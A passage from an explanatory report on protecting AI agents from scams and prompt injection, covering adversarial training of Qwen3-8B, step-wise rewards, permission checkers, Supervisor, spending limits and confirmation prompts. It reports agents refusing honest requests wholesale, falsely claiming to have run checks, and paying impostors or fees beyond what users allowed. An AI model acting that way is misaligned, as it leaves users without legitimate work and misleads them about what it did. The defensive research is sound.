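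He and colleagues used this method on Qwen3-8B in a system called META-SEA. The system started with 48 scams written by GPT-5.4, which also played the impostor. After each conversation, GPT-5.4 revised the scam and kept notes on what had worked, so Qwen3-8B faced changing attacks. Training included two honest requests for every three attacks to discourage the model from refusing everything. None of the 320 scams in the final test appeared in training.

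| Qwen3-8B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese scams that succeeded | 84.3% | 38.8% |
| English scams that succeeded | 90.0% | 41.3% |
| Chinese scams with injection that succeeded | 86.2% | 51.3% |
| Honest Chinese requests completed | 100% | 87.5% |
| Honest English requests completed | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| False claims of action, Chinese | 120 | 37 |

In English, the model fell for fewer scams after training and also completed more honest requests, so extra suspicion can't explain both changes. Part of the gain on honest requests may come from better tool use, because before training the model failed on 30% of honest English requests without refusing any. Its general ability barely changed, with its score on a mathematics test falling from 87.4 to 86.6.

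The model received a reward after every turn as well as at the end. Real checks, such as calling a contact, earned points. Transfers and password disclosures lost points, and resisting pressure earned a bonus. At the end, the model gained 1 point if the attack had failed and lost 0.5 if it had succeeded. To see why the rewards along the way matter, suppose that a check earns 0.5 and a transfer costs 1 (invented values), and leave out the bonus:

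| What the agent does | Reward for the outcome only | Reward for steps and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses at once | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Calls the real contact, then refuses | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Pays | −0.5 | −1.5 |

If training rewards only the outcome, refusing at once is the easiest way to get the full reward. Calling the contact takes extra effort without increasing the reward, so training doesn't encourage it.

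He and colleagues tested this on 40 of the Chinese scams. The model made 25% of the possible checks when rewarded for each step and 14% when rewarded only at the end, hardly more than the 12% it made after the first round of training. Attacks succeeded 40.0% of the time with step rewards and 47.5% without them, a difference of three scams that could easily be chance. He and colleagues conclude that the model rewarded only at the end learned to refuse without verifying. Its lower rate of checking fits this, but they don't report how often it also refused honest requests.

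The increase in checks is unsurprising, since the training rewarded them. The drop in false claims is more interesting because the reward did not depend on them. Perhaps a model that learns to run checks has fewer occasions to claim falsely that it ran one.

Varied training seems to protect agents better. When the scams and the impostor's notes stayed fixed during training, 25 of the 40 test scams succeeded, compared with 16 when they changed. More training didn't always help. The number of successful scams fell from 29 after one round to 16 after five, then rose slightly to 18 after seven.

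GPT-5.4 played the impostor in both the training and the final test, so the trained model may partly have learned to resist GPT-5.4's style. However, people wrote the test scams, and practice on model-written scams helped against them. This is encouraging because Anthropic reports that human experts consistently find more creative attacks on its browser agent than automated systems do. But the trained model still fell for more than a third of the human-written scams, about as many as GLM-5 did with five written rules and no extra training.

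### Checks outside the model

A firm that requires a call-back doesn't depend on its clerk being suspicious. Boots tried two kinds of help for an agent whose misleading partner wanted it to publish a briefing without the user's approval. One showed the agent where a report came from, including the earlier reports and sources behind it. The other gave the agent trusted results on whether the evidence supported the claims, and told it to check those results and the user's permissions.

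| | Unauthorised requests | Honest tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's identity only | 38 of 80 (47.5%) | 80 of 80 |
| Origin of the report added | 61 of 80 (76.3%) | 80 of 80 |
| Evidence and permission checks added | 12 of 80 (15.0%) | 80 of 80 |

Information about the report's origin made the agent less safe, but Boots did not establish why. A visible history may have made the request look more official, much as a genuine mailbox makes a false invoice more convincing. An agent can know where a report came from without knowing what its user has allowed.

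The checks cut unauthorised requests by four-fifths without preventing any honest work, even though half of the honest tasks required the agent to publish something. Boots didn't test the parts separately, so either the instructions or the trusted results may account for most of the reduction. The experiment also used only one small model and two kinds of briefing. Most of the remaining failures were in event briefings, which had a failure rate of 27.5%, compared with 2.5% for resource briefings.

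A separate program compared every request with the user's actual permissions and blocked all the unauthorised ones, including those 12. Like a bank's rule that a payment needs a second signature, this check doesn't depend on how persuasive the message is. But it can't block a fraudulent request that the permissions allow. If a firm has authorised payment of a supplier's invoices, the program would still let a false invoice through unless it also compared the account number with the one on file.

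Wu and colleagues built Supervisor, which checks each action before a web agent carries it out. First it compares the page with facts the agent already has, such as an employer's correct address. Then it works out from the user's request which actions are allowed and how sensitive the submitted data may be. A request to read reviews, for example, wouldn't justify downloading a file or submitting a card number. Supervisor blocks any action that fails either test.

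| Defence | Relative fall in attack success | Honest tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81.7% |
| Safety rules in the instructions | Smallest of the five defences | 81.4% |
| AGrail, which checks actions against a list of safety points | 63.9% | 72.4% |
| Supervisor | 78.1% | 79.0% |

A 78.1% reduction would bring the average success rate from 67.5% to about 15%. Supervisor also made tasks take 7.7% longer. Its results hardly changed when a different model did the checking, and attacks succeeded 17.2% of the time with both the small Qwen3-8B and GPT-5. This suggests the protection comes mainly from asking specific questions at the right moment, not from the checker's intelligence.

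The test favoured Supervisor, though, because Wu and colleagues designed every attack to conflict with either the known facts or the user's goal, the two conflicts Supervisor checks for. A shop that takes an ordinary payment and never delivers may conflict with neither. Supervisor also had trouble with vague requests. When the user told the agent only to "complete the form", Supervisor sometimes allowed a malicious field for private information.

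### Limits on what an agent may do

In its March 2026 statement, OpenAI concludes from the resemblance between prompt injection and social engineering that it should also limit the damage from attacks that succeed. Filters that try to spot malicious text usually miss fully developed attacks, because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. When ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, a safeguard called Safe Url either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer.

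A spending limit applies the same idea to payments. A limit of ¥1,000 a day would have prevented at least nine-tenths of the ¥10,250 that GLM-5 sent to the supposed mother in the test by He and colleagues, even if the agent had fully believed the story. It would also have blocked the same payments in a real emergency. None of the defence tests in this section measured either effect. Software would need to enforce the limit, because some agents in *ScamWorld* treated a budget in the user's request as permission to pay unexpected fees.

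Asking the user to confirm a payment works only if the user reads the request. The Decoder reports that OpenAI advises users to check confirmation requests carefully and to avoid broad instructions, such as telling an agent to take whatever action their emails need. But the FTC's review found that people get used to warnings, and users who are asked about every purchase will learn to click "yes" without reading. A confirmation request is more useful if it states any unusual terms, such as a deposit that won't count towards the rent.

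Training and product safeguards have made much more progress against prompt injection than early statements suggested. Fortune reported that in December 2025 OpenAI thought the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 later resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. That result is still compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2%. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers had a 2.0% success rate within 15 attempts against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

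An agent that resists injection won't necessarily resist fraud. Opus 5 still fell for 7% of the scams in the follow-up study by He, Zheng and colleagues. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but says using one won't always be feasible or affordable.

### Why reminders work better on models

Reminders and written rules have helped recent models more than lessons have helped people. The most likely reason is that developers can give every copy of an agent the same instructions before every task, whereas people forget their lessons within weeks or months, if they read them at all. An agent that starts each task without memories of the last one also can't get tired of rereading the instructions.

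A model receives a standing instruction with every task, so the instruction is more like a warning on every email than a yearly course. Part of the apparent difference between people and models therefore comes from testing people on training they have to remember and models on an instruction they have just been given. To compare them fairly, researchers would have to show people the same instruction immediately before each task, on honest sites as well as scams.

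An instruction that is always present may still lose some of its influence during a long conversation. He and colleagues let the impostor in their tests keep talking for 40 rounds, but didn't measure whether the rules worked less well towards the end.

When many firms use identical agents, the agents can all make the same mistaken refusal, just as they can all make the same mistaken payment. If 1,000 clerks each independently distrust 3% of honest suppliers, a typical supplier has trouble with about 30 of them. If 1,000 firms use identical agents that distrust the same 3%, most suppliers have no trouble, but that 3% can't get paid by any of the firms.
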